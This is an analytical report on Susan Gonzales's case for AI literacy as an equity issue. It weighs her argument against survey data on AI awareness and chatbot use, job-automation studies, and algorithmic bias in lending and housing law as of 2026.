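# Susan Gonzales on AI Literacy as a Civil Rights and Equity Issue

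## Who Susan Gonzales is and what she argues

Susan Gonzales is an American technology policy specialist who founded AIandYou, a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that teaches the public about artificial intelligence (AI). She left a policy job at Facebook in 2019 to start it. Gonzales argues that people who do not understand AI will miss its benefits and be less able to protect themselves from its harms. In her view, the United States would then repeat the digital divide, the gap between groups in access to computers and the internet and in the skill to use them.

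The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI will worsen racial disparities it didn't create* (2026) illustrates that older gap with remote schooling during the COVID-19 pandemic. Students in affluent homes could join classes over fast home connections, while many poorer children, and many college students of color, had to park near a library or shop and use its free Wi-Fi from the car. The term "AI divide" describes a similar gap between groups that understand AI and benefit from it and groups that do not. *The AI Generation*, from the United Nations Regional Information Centre (UNRIC), defines the divide more broadly to include unequal access to AI, benefits from it and opportunities in it, between regions as well as social groups.

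Gonzales's remedy is AI literacy, meaning a basic understanding of what AI is, where people meet it in daily life, and what its benefits and risks are. It does not require the ability to build AI. In Girl Geek X's *AI & the 2024 Election* (2024), a talk to an audience of women, she said she did not mean "becoming a data scientist or anything like that". She deliberately sets a low bar, but some of what she hopes literacy will achieve requires much more than this basic understanding.

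### From telecom policy to AIandYou

Before Facebook, Gonzales worked for more than 20 years in external affairs, policy and communications at large companies, according to *Susan Gonzales*, a profile from the League of United Latin American Citizens (LULAC). One was the cable company Comcast, where she led community engagement for policy, according to Brookings' *Susan Gonzales*. She then spent five years at Facebook, where she launched similar work.

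Gonzales's fullest account of her motives is a July 2023 interview, Latina to Latina's *Why Susan Gonzales Wants You to Understand Artificial Intelligence*. The host, Alicia Menendez, asked why explaining opaque policy to ordinary people had come to feel so urgent to her, and Gonzales answered by talking about her parents. Her father grew up in Van Horn, in West Texas, where discrimination against people of Mexican descent ended his schooling at sixth grade and where he was beaten for speaking Spanish. He taught her that because another Latina had helped her get to Washington, it was now her job to pull up four others.

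AIandYou's main product is free online material in plain English and Spanish: short explainer videos, glossaries, lists of common questions and selected news. Gonzales has also taught an introductory course, AI-101, to "thousands of individuals" across the country, according to her PowerToFly speaker biography, *Susan Gonzales*. In October 2023, AIandYou's *A multicultural campaign to educate voters about misinformation* (2023) announced a voter education effort. AIandYou's *Breaking Barriers* (2024) introduced material for teachers and students the next spring, after educators at an AIandYou town hall raised concerns about generative AI. AIandYou's *AI and Seniors simplifies complex AI concepts and explain practical applications* (2025) then announced a program for older people. These announcements list materials and partners but give no figures on what anyone learned, so the group's effect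 is harder to establish than its reach.

Gonzales also hosts AIandYou's podcast. Its guests have included a Microsoft researcher who explained how machines learn, a specialist in technology for disabled people, and a fair-housing expert who discussed bias in mortgage lending.

AIandYou's description of its audience has changed over the years. In an older version, which the World Economic Forum still carries in *AI and You*, the group educates "communities of color". Its press statements from 2023 and 2024 use the term "marginalized communities", which Gonzales told Girl Geek X means women, people of color, LGBTQ and disabled people, and others, who together make up well over half the country. By January 2025 AIandYou was describing its audience as "ordinary people". The narrower focus remains, however. EdSurge's *Inside the Push to Bring AI Literacy to Schools and Colleges* (2024) described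 her as working to bring AI education to underserved communities, meaning groups that have had less access to services and opportunities. In her work these are mainly communities of color, Latinos and people on low incomes.

Some of the group's money has come from the technology industry or from people who made their fortunes in it. In 2023, AIandYou's website listed two supporters, Amazon and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative-leaning news service, reported in a hostile article, *Zuckerberg-Backed Nonprofit Launches Campaign On AI 'Misinformation' In 2024 Election*, that the Initiative had given $125,000 since 2020. AIandYou named the Latino Community Foundation and the broadcaster TelevisaUnivision as supporters of its campaign on AI misinformation in the 2024 election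 in *Nonprofit Partners with Top National Community Organizations* (2024). The sums on record are small, and nothing suggests that donors wrote the group's message, although companies that sell AI tools would also advise people to try them.

Gonzales also served on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president. The committee's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists her alongside a senior vice president of Google, a co-founder of Anthropic and a director from the AFL-CIO labor federation. She co-chaired the committee's work on education and awareness, according to LULAC, and co-wrote its *Enhancing Artificial Intelligence Literacy for the United States of America* (2023).

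### The argument, step by step

Gonzales makes her case in pieces, across interviews, talks and press statements. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. AI already shapes daily life.
2. Many people do not notice it.
3. People who do not understand AI will neither adopt the useful tools nor protect themselves from the harmful ones.
4. Underserved communities therefore lose twice.
5. The time to do something about it is short.

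In two of the main interviews, Gonzales was speaking with friends. One was Menendez, who told listeners that Gonzales had been her mentor and had opened doors for her. The other was Miriam Vogel, who interviewed her in *Bridging the Gap Between Technology and Communities with Susan Gonzales* (2025), an episode of In AI We Trust?, the podcast Vogel co-hosts. Vogel chaired NAIAC while Gonzales sat on it and runs EqualAI, a nonprofit on whose board Gonzales has served. Menendez, at least, did not press Gonzales on the weak points of her argument, so this report examines them.

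Gonzales says AI is already everywhere. She gave Latina to Latina two everyday examples, unlocking a device with your face and getting suggestions from a shopping site. When people ask her what time they started using AI that day, she asks them what time they logged on. She distinguishes predictive AI, which guesses what a person will do and makes recommendations based on that, from generative AI such as ChatGPT, which produces text in response to a typed request.

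Gonzales uses a bakery to explain why people miss the predictive kind of AI. Customers see the pastries but not the recipes. Online, the pastries are whatever appears on the screen, and the recipes are the algorithms, the instructions that tell the computer what to do. The analogy works well for beginners, but a baker writes a recipe, while a modern AI system works out most of its own rules from data about past behavior. A listener who takes the analogy at face value might look for bias in the people who write the algorithms and not think to ask about the data. AIandYou's own election video does explain that AI needs data to work.

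Her evidence that people fail to notice AI is weaker. AIandYou stated in 2025 that many older people use voice assistants such as Alexa or Siri without fully realizing that AI powers them, and that 60% of Americans over 50 are unsure about AI's impact, but it cited no survey for either claim. The first claim is plausible anyway. The second doesn't show that people fail to notice AI, because someone can know that Siri is AI and still be unsure about AI's impact.

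Gonzales's central argument is that people won't adopt AI tools they don't understand. She traces it to her time at Facebook, where she worked on policy with an accessibility team that then had one member. AI was letting blind people use the platform, and she wondered what it might do for women, people of color and other marginalized groups. Her example is a small business owner who runs everything from a phone. New AI tools could probably improve that owner's marketing, she told Latina to Latina, but people in her communities will not look for them "if we don't have a fundamental understanding of what they are".

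The Facebook story does not really support this. The blind users benefited because someone built the technology into a product they wanted to use, and nothing in her account suggests that they first had to learn what AI was. The same is true of her example of a patient whose mammogram an AI system helps to read. People often benefit from AI without deciding to use it. Her claim is much stronger for tools that people have to seek out and choose, such as a marketing assistant or a chatbot. The business run from a phone is an example of this.

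Gonzales's first advice for self-protection concerns cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser and that companies can use to track people across the web. On every new site, she opens the settings and turns off all but the strictly required cookies, which she says gives her power over what others learn about her. AI systems use such data to make predictions. She told Girl Geek X that her clicks alone probably reveal that she is a Hispanic woman living in the Bay Area.

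The other danger she returns to is the deepfake, a realistic but fabricated image, video or recording. In the 2024 talk she cited a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary, and an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump among Black people that drew a million hits before anyone labeled it. AIandYou advised voters to believe nothing until they had researched it. That is hard to do, even for Gonzales. She said she lives and breathes AI, yet she had almost clicked on a fake advertisement in which Taylor Swift promoted cookware. She held back because she wondered why Swift would be doing that, a question that takes ordinary skepticism and no knowledge of AI. AI literacy may make people quicker to ask such questions, but her example suggests that it does not make them safe from deepfakes.

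Gonzales's examples suggest that people who avoid AI miss many of its benefits but still face most of its harms, though she does not spell this out. This is the best reason her examples give for why underserved communities would both miss AI's benefits and suffer its harms. Someone who never opens ChatGPT forgoes whatever it offers, but still gets the robocall and may still lose a job to software. Gonzales warned in 2024 that AI would replace administrative assistants, paralegals and translators.

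This holds for everyone, however, so to reach a conclusion about underserved communities, Gonzales needs the further premise that they understand AI less well than others do. AIandYou gives "low awareness of AI in these communities" as the reason for its founding but offers no measurement of it. The only comparison in her 2024 talk was between men and women. She said an article had reported that 70% of ChatGPT's users were men, and called this a bad sign. Separately, she expects more harm because propagandists choose their targets. She argued that women and people of color had decided recent elections and would therefore attract the most deception. Just before the vote, she made a similar point about Latinos to Axios in *How Latinos can avoid election misinformation* (2024), adding that anyone could now create misinformation from a laptop at home. If she is right about the targeting, these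 voters face more risk even when they understand AI as well as everyone else does.

Gonzales also presents AI literacy as urgent. "It's not coming later. It's here," she said in 2023, and she used nearly the same words a year later. In 2024 she also co-wrote an article for UNESCO, "AI literacy and the new Digital Divide", subtitled "A Global Call for Action". The summary of the 2025 episode of In AI We Trust?, in the podcast's words rather than hers, describes her as working to prevent an "AI divide" before the "window" for sharing in AI's opportunities closes. The same year, the careers platform PowerToFly advertised a session with her, *Closing the AI Divide* (2025), as a discussion of how to close the knowledge gap before it becomes a "full-blown digital divide".

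The comparison with the digital divide has the most history behind it of any part of her case, and it supports her worry that gaps of this kind last. Students were still hunting for Wi-Fi in parking lots in 2020, decades after the web became public. But a gap that stays open for decades is different from a window about to shut, and neither the summary nor the session notice explains what would shut it. The older divide was also as much about equipment and connections as knowledge, and a family without them cannot load a free video on aiandyou.org. Du and Turner Lee (2025), in *Why AI readiness requires digital literacy and inclusion*, argue for building access and basic digital skills alongside AI literacy, and note that the Trump administration had pulled $2.75 billion in Digital Equity Act funding that May.

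### Is it a civil rights issue?

Gonzales co-wrote a 2022 World Economic Forum report that AIandYou lists as "A Blueprint for Equity and Inclusion in AI". But the phrase "civil rights" does not appear in her interview with Latina to Latina, her talk to Girl Geek X or the AIandYou press statements from 2023 to 2025. Her Girl Geek X talk comes closest, with an election video that urges viewers to protect their "right to vote" based on accurate information.

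The civil rights wording comes from advocacy groups working on related problems. Color Of Change, a racial justice organization, calls the development and regulation of AI "a critical battleground in the fight for civil rights" in its *Black Tech Agenda* (2024). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition with its own technology center, devoted an episode of its podcast, Pod for the Cause, to the subject. The guests on that episode, *Centering Tech and AI on Civil Rights*, included a policy analyst from the Latino organization UnidosUS. People who call AI literacy a civil rights issue can mean at least three things, and Gonzales's statements support some of these meanings more than others.

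Equal access to a benefit is the meaning closest to what she says. Her father's schooling is the plainest case of denied access, because a public institution shut him out as a child for his ancestry. Nobody bars Latinos from ChatGPT, and the AI divide she describes comes from unfamiliarity, fear and a shortage of clear explanations in Spanish. It would be hard to name a defendant. One can still call the divide unjust and think that schools and governments ought to fix it, but that claim is more about fair distribution and public duty than about a right that someone has violated. The lesson she took from her father, to pull others up, also fits this reading.

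Color Of Change focuses on protection from discrimination, here from algorithmic bias, which means systematic errors or unequal results in a computer system's decisions that put a group at a disadvantage. Gonzales has covered the problem, most directly in the podcast episode on housing and lending. The term "civil rights" fits most naturally here, because American law already forbids discrimination in both areas. It is less clear what literacy adds, since a lender has the same obligation not to discriminate whether or not the applicant knows what an algorithm is.

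The phrase can also mean having a voice in how AI gets built and governed. Gonzales has been consistent on this point. According to the notes for a radio interview, Women@Work's *Susan Gonzales on AI Literacy and Diversity* (2024), she stressed the need for diverse voices in AI development and policy to prevent bias, and AIandYou's older statement of purpose refers to a more inclusive AI ecosystem. Basic literacy could plausibly help people influence policy. For example, a parent who knows roughly how a recommendation system works can ask better questions of a school board that wants to buy one. It is harder for basic literacy to help people take part in development, because Gonzales's definition leaves out the technical skills that the work requires. People with those skills are more often guests on her podcast than students of her videos. One of them, Rhonda Allen, was running /dev/color,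 a nonprofit that helps Black software engineers advance in their industry.

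## Jobs and small businesses: does lack of understanding keep people from AI's benefits?

Gonzales told Latina to Latina in July 2023 that her communities would not pursue AI tools they did not understand. Her worry now looks better founded for people on low incomes, who still use chatbots less, than for Black and Hispanic adults, who by early 2026 were using them at least as much as White adults. It was reasonable in 2023 to expect racial gaps in use, because surveys showed that awareness of AI differed widely between racial groups.

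### What people knew in 2022

In December 2022, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center tested whether 11,004 American adults could recognize AI in daily life. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023) published the results two months later in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, and Gonzales's advisory committee relied on them. The test had six multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers and a "not sure" option. In one, the right answer was a fitness tracker that analyzes exercise and sleep, and the wrong ones were a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter. Pew counted six right answers as high awareness, three to five as medium and two or fewer as low.

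Only 14% of Black adults and 23% of Hispanic adults had high awareness, compared with 34% of White adults and 40% of Asian adults. Nearly half of Black adults (47%) had low awareness. The gaps by education were wider. Among people with no more than a high school diploma, 14% got everything right, compared with 53% of those with a postgraduate degree. The racial averages aren't adjusted for education or income, so differences in those may explain some of the racial gap.

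The figures are dated, because Pew asked its questions within weeks of ChatGPT's release and the only chatbots in the test were customer service chatbots. It is also unclear how much people lose by failing such a test. The hardest question was about email services that sort out spam, and 49% of adults did not get it right, though most of them presumably had a working spam filter.

### Who uses AI now

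In February 2026, Pew surveyed another 5,119 adults and found that 49% of them used chatbots such as ChatGPT (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The table combines these results with the 2022 scores from Kennedy and colleagues. The figures for Asian adults cover English speakers only.

| Group | High awareness, 2022 | Low awareness, 2022 | Heard a lot about chatbots, 2026 | Use chatbots, 2026 |
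| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 34% | 28% | 41% | 46% |
| Hispanic | 23% | 39% | 41% | 49% |
| Black | 14% | 47% | 44% | 49% |
| Asian | 40% | 21% | 68% | 70% |
| Lower income | 15% | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| Middle income | 33% | 26% | 44% | 49% |
| Upper income | 52% | 15% | 59% | 66% |

Black adults came last by a wide margin among the racial groups in 2022. In 2026 they were three percentage points more likely than White adults to use chatbots, a difference too small to mean much. Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026) shows the same pattern in daily use, with 26% of Hispanic, 24% of Black and 20% of White adults using chatbots every day. Among people with jobs, 36% or 37% of each of these groups used chatbots for work. Asian adults were well ahead on every measure and stayed ahead when Pew accounted for gender, age, income and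 education.

In the 2026 survey, Pew asked people how much they had heard about AI but did not repeat its six-question quiz. That is a much weaker measure of knowledge than the quiz, so Black and Hispanic adults might still score lower if they took the quiz again. If they would, the knowledge gap no longer holds back their use of chatbots. If they wouldn't, the gap has closed, and people may well have learned about AI by using it. In either case, Gonzales can't assume that people have to understand AI before they use it.

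In 2022, upper-income adults were far more aware of AI than lower-income adults, and in 2026 they were 25 percentage points more likely to use chatbots. Gonzales would predict this, but knowledge may not be the cause. People who earn more are also more likely to have desk jobs, where a chatbot is useful and an employer may pay for it.

Gonzales compares groups only once, citing an article that put men at 70% of ChatGPT's users. That figure is out of date. Gottfried and colleagues found that equal shares of men and women use ChatGPT, although men are somewhat more likely to use a chatbot every day (27% versus 20%).

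Among teenagers, the racial gap is the reverse of the one Gonzales fears. Egypt Independent, citing Pew, reported that just under 70% of Black and Hispanic teens had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of White teens, and that use rose slightly with household income. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*, based on a survey of 1,458 teens in autumn 2025, reports that 37% of Black teens felt very or extremely confident with chatbots, compared with 23% of White teens.

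The same survey gives a reason not to count chatbot use as a benefit in itself. About one in five teens from households earning under $75,000 said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in richer households. Some of those students may be getting tutoring that their parents could not have paid for, and others may be learning less because the chatbot does the work. Lessons about AI could matter a good deal for these students, but the purpose would be to help them use it well, since they have already adopted it.

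### Why half of adults stay away

Pew also asked adults who never use chatbots why they don't. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Why don't people use chatbots?* that 60% named lack of interest as a major reason, 54% named worry about what would happen to their personal information, and 45% named distrust of the answers. Not knowing how to use a chatbot came fourth, at 29%. Since non-users are about half the population, that is roughly one adult in seven. Gonzales's explanation applies to many people, but it is not the main one non-users give.

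Gonzales could reply that people are uninterested because nobody has shown them what the tools can do, which is probably true for some. But it is a poor explanation of the worries about privacy and accuracy. She herself teaches people to guard their data and to doubt what they see online, and someone who followed both lessons might sensibly decide not to use chatbots.

### The owner with a phone

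*The Main Street AI Paradox*, a June 2026 brief by the Association for Enterprise Opportunity on owners with fewer than 10 employees, contains the closest match to Gonzales's small business owner. It draws on a nationally representative survey from 2025, in which 24.8% of Latino owners used AI, compared with 10.3% of white owners. A difference remained after the association accounted for education, income, industry and online presence.

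That lead may be overstated, because a larger survey did not find it. The Stanford Latino Entrepreneurship Initiative surveyed 5,059 Latino and 5,035 white owners between August and November 2025. *Latino Business Owners Talk About AI, VC, and Inflation* (Steen, 2026) reports that the two groups had adopted AI at roughly similar rates and that use in both had more than doubled in a year. In the previous survey, about 20% of each group used AI (Stanford University, 2025). Stanford counts only firms with at least one paid employee, while the association includes people who work alone. Stanford also recruits from online panels, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than other owners. Despite these differences, neither survey found Latino owners lagging behind in AI use.

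Estimates of how many small firms use AI at all vary even more. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, reported that 58% of small businesses use generative AI. The Association for Enterprise Opportunity found rates of 20% among very small firms with employees and only 8.4% among solo operators, who make up most American businesses.

Many owners who run everything from a phone are probably solo operators, so solo operators' reasons for not using AI matter most for Gonzales's example. They were no more likely than employers to say that they lacked technical skills or had trouble keeping up with technology, but they were more likely to say that AI was not relevant to their business (32% versus 21%). Of the solo operators who did use AI, 92% reported a positive effect. The owners who tried it were probably the ones with the most use for it, so this figure does not show that the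 others are wrong.

This partly supports Gonzales's argument. An owner who wrongly thinks AI has nothing to do with her work does lack understanding, and a lesson could fix that. But a demonstration that a particular tool can draft her invoices or answer customers' messages would help her more than a glossary or a general explanation of predictive AI. The association itself recommends teaching for concrete business needs over raising general awareness.

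An online presence was the strongest predictor of AI use that the association found. Among businesses with a website or social media page, 19.3% used AI, compared with 2.8% of those without. Owners who are already online may be keener on technology, so building a website for the others would not necessarily lead them to use AI. Gonzales's owner could be in either group, because she might use her phone to run an Instagram page or only to take calls.

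### Does knowing more make people more willing?

Gonzales's intuition that knowledge leads to use is common. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked 301 people online whether those who know more about AI want to use it more, and 64% said yes. But in seven studies, the researchers mostly found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more.

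In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI, then rated how far they would let a chatbot do four writing assignments, from 1 (would not use it) to 5 (would submit its text as written). Each extra right answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or about half a point for ten more right answers. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, people who knew less about AI were also more inclined to prefer it over a human for five different tasks. Tully and colleagues think this is because people who don't know how AI works find it magical and are in awe of it.

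The effect is modest. The published statistics imply that AI knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in willingness among the students and 10% in the national sample. In another study, which measured 1,000 people's general interest in AI products, it accounted for less than 1%.

Whether people who know more about AI are keener on it also depends on the task. In the last study, some participants judged tasks that seem to call for human traits such as emotion or humor, and others judged tasks that seem to need only traits such as logic. People who knew more were again less keen on AI for the first kind of task, but they were keener on it for the second. If this carries over to small businesses, Gonzales could be right about an owner who needs a sales forecast but wrong about one who wants a funny advertisement.

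Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, went back to the one study of the seven that had asked people about their actual use of AI. The 401 participants had reported how often they used five kinds of tool over six months, and Tully and colleagues had averaged the answers. Inouzhe Valdes separated them:

- For image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps, each standard deviation of extra AI knowledge cut the odds of having used the tool by 32%.
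- For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it cut the odds by 6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

When the original study's control variables were included, the link for writing assistants grew and became significant for how often people used them, so the link is better described as weak and unstable than absent. Still, knowledge seems to make little difference in either direction for the most familiar kind of AI tool.

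None of these studies shows that an AI course would make people less willing to use AI. Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew rather than teaching them, so some other trait could explain both the knowledge and the reluctance. What people learn may also matter. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who understood AI ethics better were slightly less accepting of AI, for both personal and professional uses. Gonzales might count some of that as success, because she wants people to protect themselves as well as adopt useful tools. But a course that makes people warier of AI may not also make them more eager to adopt it, and she tends to talk as if one basic understanding would do both.

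### When the job itself is at risk

Gonzales's other economic worry is about jobs. The most detailed numbers on Latino workers come from Galdámez, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *On the Frontlines*, a report by the UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute. It uses scores that the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne published in 2017, which estimate how likely computer-controlled equipment is to take over each occupation, on a scale from 0 to 0.99. The UCLA team matched the scores to census data for 2018–22 and picked out the 20 largest occupations in California that scored 0.70 or more. These occupations employed 4.5 million people, of whom 2.3 million (52%) were Latino, although Latinos were only 38% of the state's workers. Black workers were not overrepresented in these occupations.

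This is a useful count of who does which job but a weak forecast of jobs lost to AI. The scores are older than today's chatbots, they apply to whole jobs when a machine may take over only some of the tasks, and they don't account for whether an employer would find the machine worth buying. Galdámez and colleagues acknowledge these problems and use the scores to identify workers who will need support, without predicting how many will be laid off.

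Among the occupations on the list, Latinos hold 93% of the jobs in one category of farm work, 82% in landscaping and 76% in construction labor. A chatbot can't do any of that work. The administrative assistants, paralegals and translators in Gonzales's warning work mainly with text, so generative AI threatens them much more directly. The UCLA figures support a claim about automation in general, but they are weak evidence of whether generative AI will hit Latino workers hardest.

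Valerie Gills is closer to what Gonzales has in mind. *A 32-year-old receptionist spent years working at a Phoenix hotel* (Figueroa, 2025) describes how the hotel brought in self-service kiosks and AI chatbots in 2023, after which Gills lost her job. Nothing in her story suggests that she had failed to understand the technology, and understanding it would not have stopped the hotel from buying it. The Next Web (2026) pointed to 23,000 job cuts at Meta and Microsoft as a sign that public worry about AI and work is not abstract. Those companies build AI, so it is also hard to believe that many of their staff lost their jobs because they lacked AI literacy.

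Training can help more when a job changes but survives, which is the usual outcome according to the UCLA report. The report cites research in which 57% of employed Latinos had few or no digital skills, compared with 31% of workers nationally. Someone who texts easily might not know how to use an employer's location app to confirm arrival at a customer's house. Nearly a third of employed Latinos also have limited English, so many cannot follow the online courses that are often their only way to learn. AIandYou's free material in Spanish addresses the language barrier, but it explains AI and does not give people practice with their employers' software.

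Someone whose job has disappeared needs a new occupation, which takes far more than a basic understanding of AI. Gills found an internship as a blog editor and was looking for a course in data analytics and software development. Apprenticeships suit many people in her position because they pay from the first day. Miami Ed Tech, a nonprofit that trains Latino students, offers two apprenticeships, covering AI, data science and web design.

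The results that training providers quote are hard to interpret. An official of the Hispanic Federation, a nonprofit that runs digital skills training with more than 50 community groups, told Figueroa that 70% of its 35,000 trainees had finished the program. She said 6,000 had gone on to new jobs and about 10,500 had gotten a six-figure salary. The last two figures seem inconsistent unless thousands of trainees got very large raises in jobs they already had. Even if the 6,000 is correct, that is only about one trainee in six, and some of them would have found new work without the training. To know how many, researchers would have to track similar applicants who did not get a place.

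Galdámez and colleagues also recommend more spending on training, a say for workers in how employers introduce new technology, a larger tax credit for low earners, and reform of unemployment insurance. A laid-off receptionist could use unemployment benefits to pay her rent while she retrained, regardless of how much she knew about AI.

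## Housing and lending: does understanding AI protect people from bias?

Gonzales devoted an episode of AIandYou's podcast to bias in housing and mortgage lending. Her guest was Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), which leads a coalition against housing discrimination. Akinwumi, now NFHA's chief AI officer, was then working on its Tech Equity Initiative. The episode notes, in NFHA's *Let Me In* (2021), include the line "If you've unfairly been denied a loan, Michael will know why."

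Akinwumi might well be able to tell whether the decision was biased if he had the lender's data. The applicant probably can't, however much she has learned about AI, because she sees only one decision and this kind of bias becomes visible only across hundreds. Her knowledge gives her little protection from the bias itself, but it can help her challenge her rejection, and occasionally such a challenge starts a case that helps other people.

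### How a model can disadvantage a group without using race

A lender can leave race out of its software and still approve applicants of different races at very different rates. Bias can enter at each step of building a scoring model, as developers collect records of past loans, choose an outcome to predict, such as default, and use software to find which facts about borrowers were associated with that outcome.

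Past lending records reflect how lenders treated people. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, cites a finding that before the 2008 financial crisis, Black women were 256% more likely than white men to receive subprime loans, which carry higher interest rates. A higher rate makes a loan harder to repay, so some of these borrowers will have defaulted on loans they could have repaid on ordinary terms. A model trained on records of those defaults will give lower scores to new applicants who resemble those borrowers. Where lenders rejected people who would have repaid, the data contains no repayments to correct the mistake.

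Deleting race from the data doesn't solve this, because other facts can stand in for it. Many American neighborhoods are still segregated, so an address reveals a good deal about race. The college an applicant attended can also indicate race. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Under that method, an applicant who had never missed a payment could lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. Earnest settled for $2.5 million in July 2025, so no court ruled on the allegation.

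Developers also have to choose what to predict. A landlord wants to know whether a tenant will pay the rent, but a screening company may have better records of something else, such as old credit card debts. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment with a government voucher that would cover part of her rent and a reference from her landlord of 17 years saying she paid on time. The screening service SafeRent scored her 324, and the management company turned her down. Her lawsuit alleged that the score relied on credit history and ignored the voucher, and so underrated Black and Hispanic applicants who had vouchers. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and agreed to largely stop scoring voucher holders for five years.

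A model is not necessarily worse than the person it replaces. The notes to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Promises and Threats of Algorithms in Housing*, a podcast episode on which Akinwumi was also a guest, acknowledge that algorithms could make decisions fairer by removing human bias, but warn that there is very little transparency or oversight. People also discriminate without software. Casey (2026), in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*, reports that City National Bank had to pay more than $31 million after the Justice Department accused it in 2023 of refusing to underwrite mortgages in mostly Black and Latino areas. The accusation did not mention an algorithm.

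### What a rejected applicant can and cannot see

In a hypothetical example, a lender gets 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 800 from the first and 600 from the second. The second group's approval rate (60%) is 0.75 times the first group's (80%). Under a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of bias. It isn't proof, because the groups may differ in income or debt, and the lender may have a good reason for a rule that affects them unequally.

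Suppose one of the 400 people the lender rejected in the second group has watched all of AIandYou's videos and suspects that software scored her. Federal law lets her ask for the main reasons for the decision. If the lender used a credit report, she can get a free copy and dispute any errors in it. She can also complain to a regulator or a fair housing group. These rights don't depend on knowing anything about AI, although a lesson might prompt her to use them.

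The lender might reply that she has too much debt for her income. That could be true, but she still wouldn't know how the lender treated the other 1,999 applicants. Asking other applicants wouldn't help much either. If ten people from each group compared results, there would be a more than one in five chance that her group had done at least as well as the other by luck.

Correcting errors changes the ratio only slightly. If 5% of rejections in each group rest on a mistake in the applicant's file, and all of those applicants get the mistake fixed and then get the loan, the second group gains 20 approvals and the first gains 10. That matters a lot to those 30 people, but it raises the ratio only from 0.75 to 0.77.

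The lender is in a much better position. Suppose it tests its model and finds that dropping one variable, such as the default rate at the applicant's college, wouldn't increase its losses on bad loans. If approvals in the second group rise to 700 while the first group stays at 800, the ratio becomes 0.875 and 100 more people get loans, without needing to know that a model existed. A real test might find a smaller improvement, or one that costs the lender money, but only someone with the lender's records can look for it. In Inman's *New video explores potential for AI bias in mortgage lending* (2023), Saleh, who sells fairness software, urges lenders to ask whether their algorithm "could be fairer" and whether they gave rejected applicants a second look.

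Mortgages are a partial exception because most lenders have to report their decisions by race, and the federal government publishes the data. A journalist or researcher can use it to work out a rough ratio for a particular bank. There is no such public record for credit card applications or for rental decisions influenced by screening services.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

Outsiders can most easily force a lender to explain an unequal ratio where the law recognizes disparate impact, which occurs when a rule looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. This matters for algorithms because intent is hard to prove when the model never receives the applicant's race. The lender can still defend the rule by showing that it has a legitimate business purpose.

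The federal government has now dropped this standard for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through rules called Regulation B. In April 2026 the bureau published a final rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, on the grounds that the act forbids only intentional discrimination. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

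The rule took effect on July 21. NFHA and three other organizations had sued in May but did not ask for a preliminary injunction to block it during the case. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the two sides will file briefs until January 12, 2027, and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the bureau. Rouzer reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29.

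Housing law has changed less. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and a federal agency can't overturn that by changing its own rules. In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) nonetheless proposed removing its disparate impact regulations and leaving the question to the courts. In August, with that proposal not yet final, HUD (2026) proposed similar cuts to the rules for organizations that receive its money. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* describes HUD as giving priority to intentional discrimination. NFHA (2026) went further, writing in a comment letter that HUD had already announced it would not enforce disparate impact claims at all.

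A renter in Louis's position can therefore still sue, but she shouldn't expect HUD to take up her case. A mortgage applicant can also use the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. Gonzales's small business owner is worse off. The credit act applies to business loans as well as consumer ones, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* notes, so if a lender's model rejects her application, Regulation B no longer helps her unless she can show intent. She could argue in court that the act itself still covers her, which is the question in the two lawsuits.

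Some states are going the other way. In September, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance affirming that civil rights protections in housing and lending remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule, and mortgage lenders are suing to block it, arguing that it pushes them toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). HUD objects to disparate impact on similar grounds. The argument has force when a lender sets a lower standard for one race to improve its ratio, but much less when a lender drops a variable it didn't need.

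### Who should have to find the bias?

In the example, which uses invented numbers, the lender's test helped five times as many people in the second group as correcting errors did. This shows why critics object to AI literacy as a remedy for bias. Teaching individuals puts the work on the people the system harmed, who have the least information and usually the least time, while audits and enforcement could fix the problem for everyone at once.

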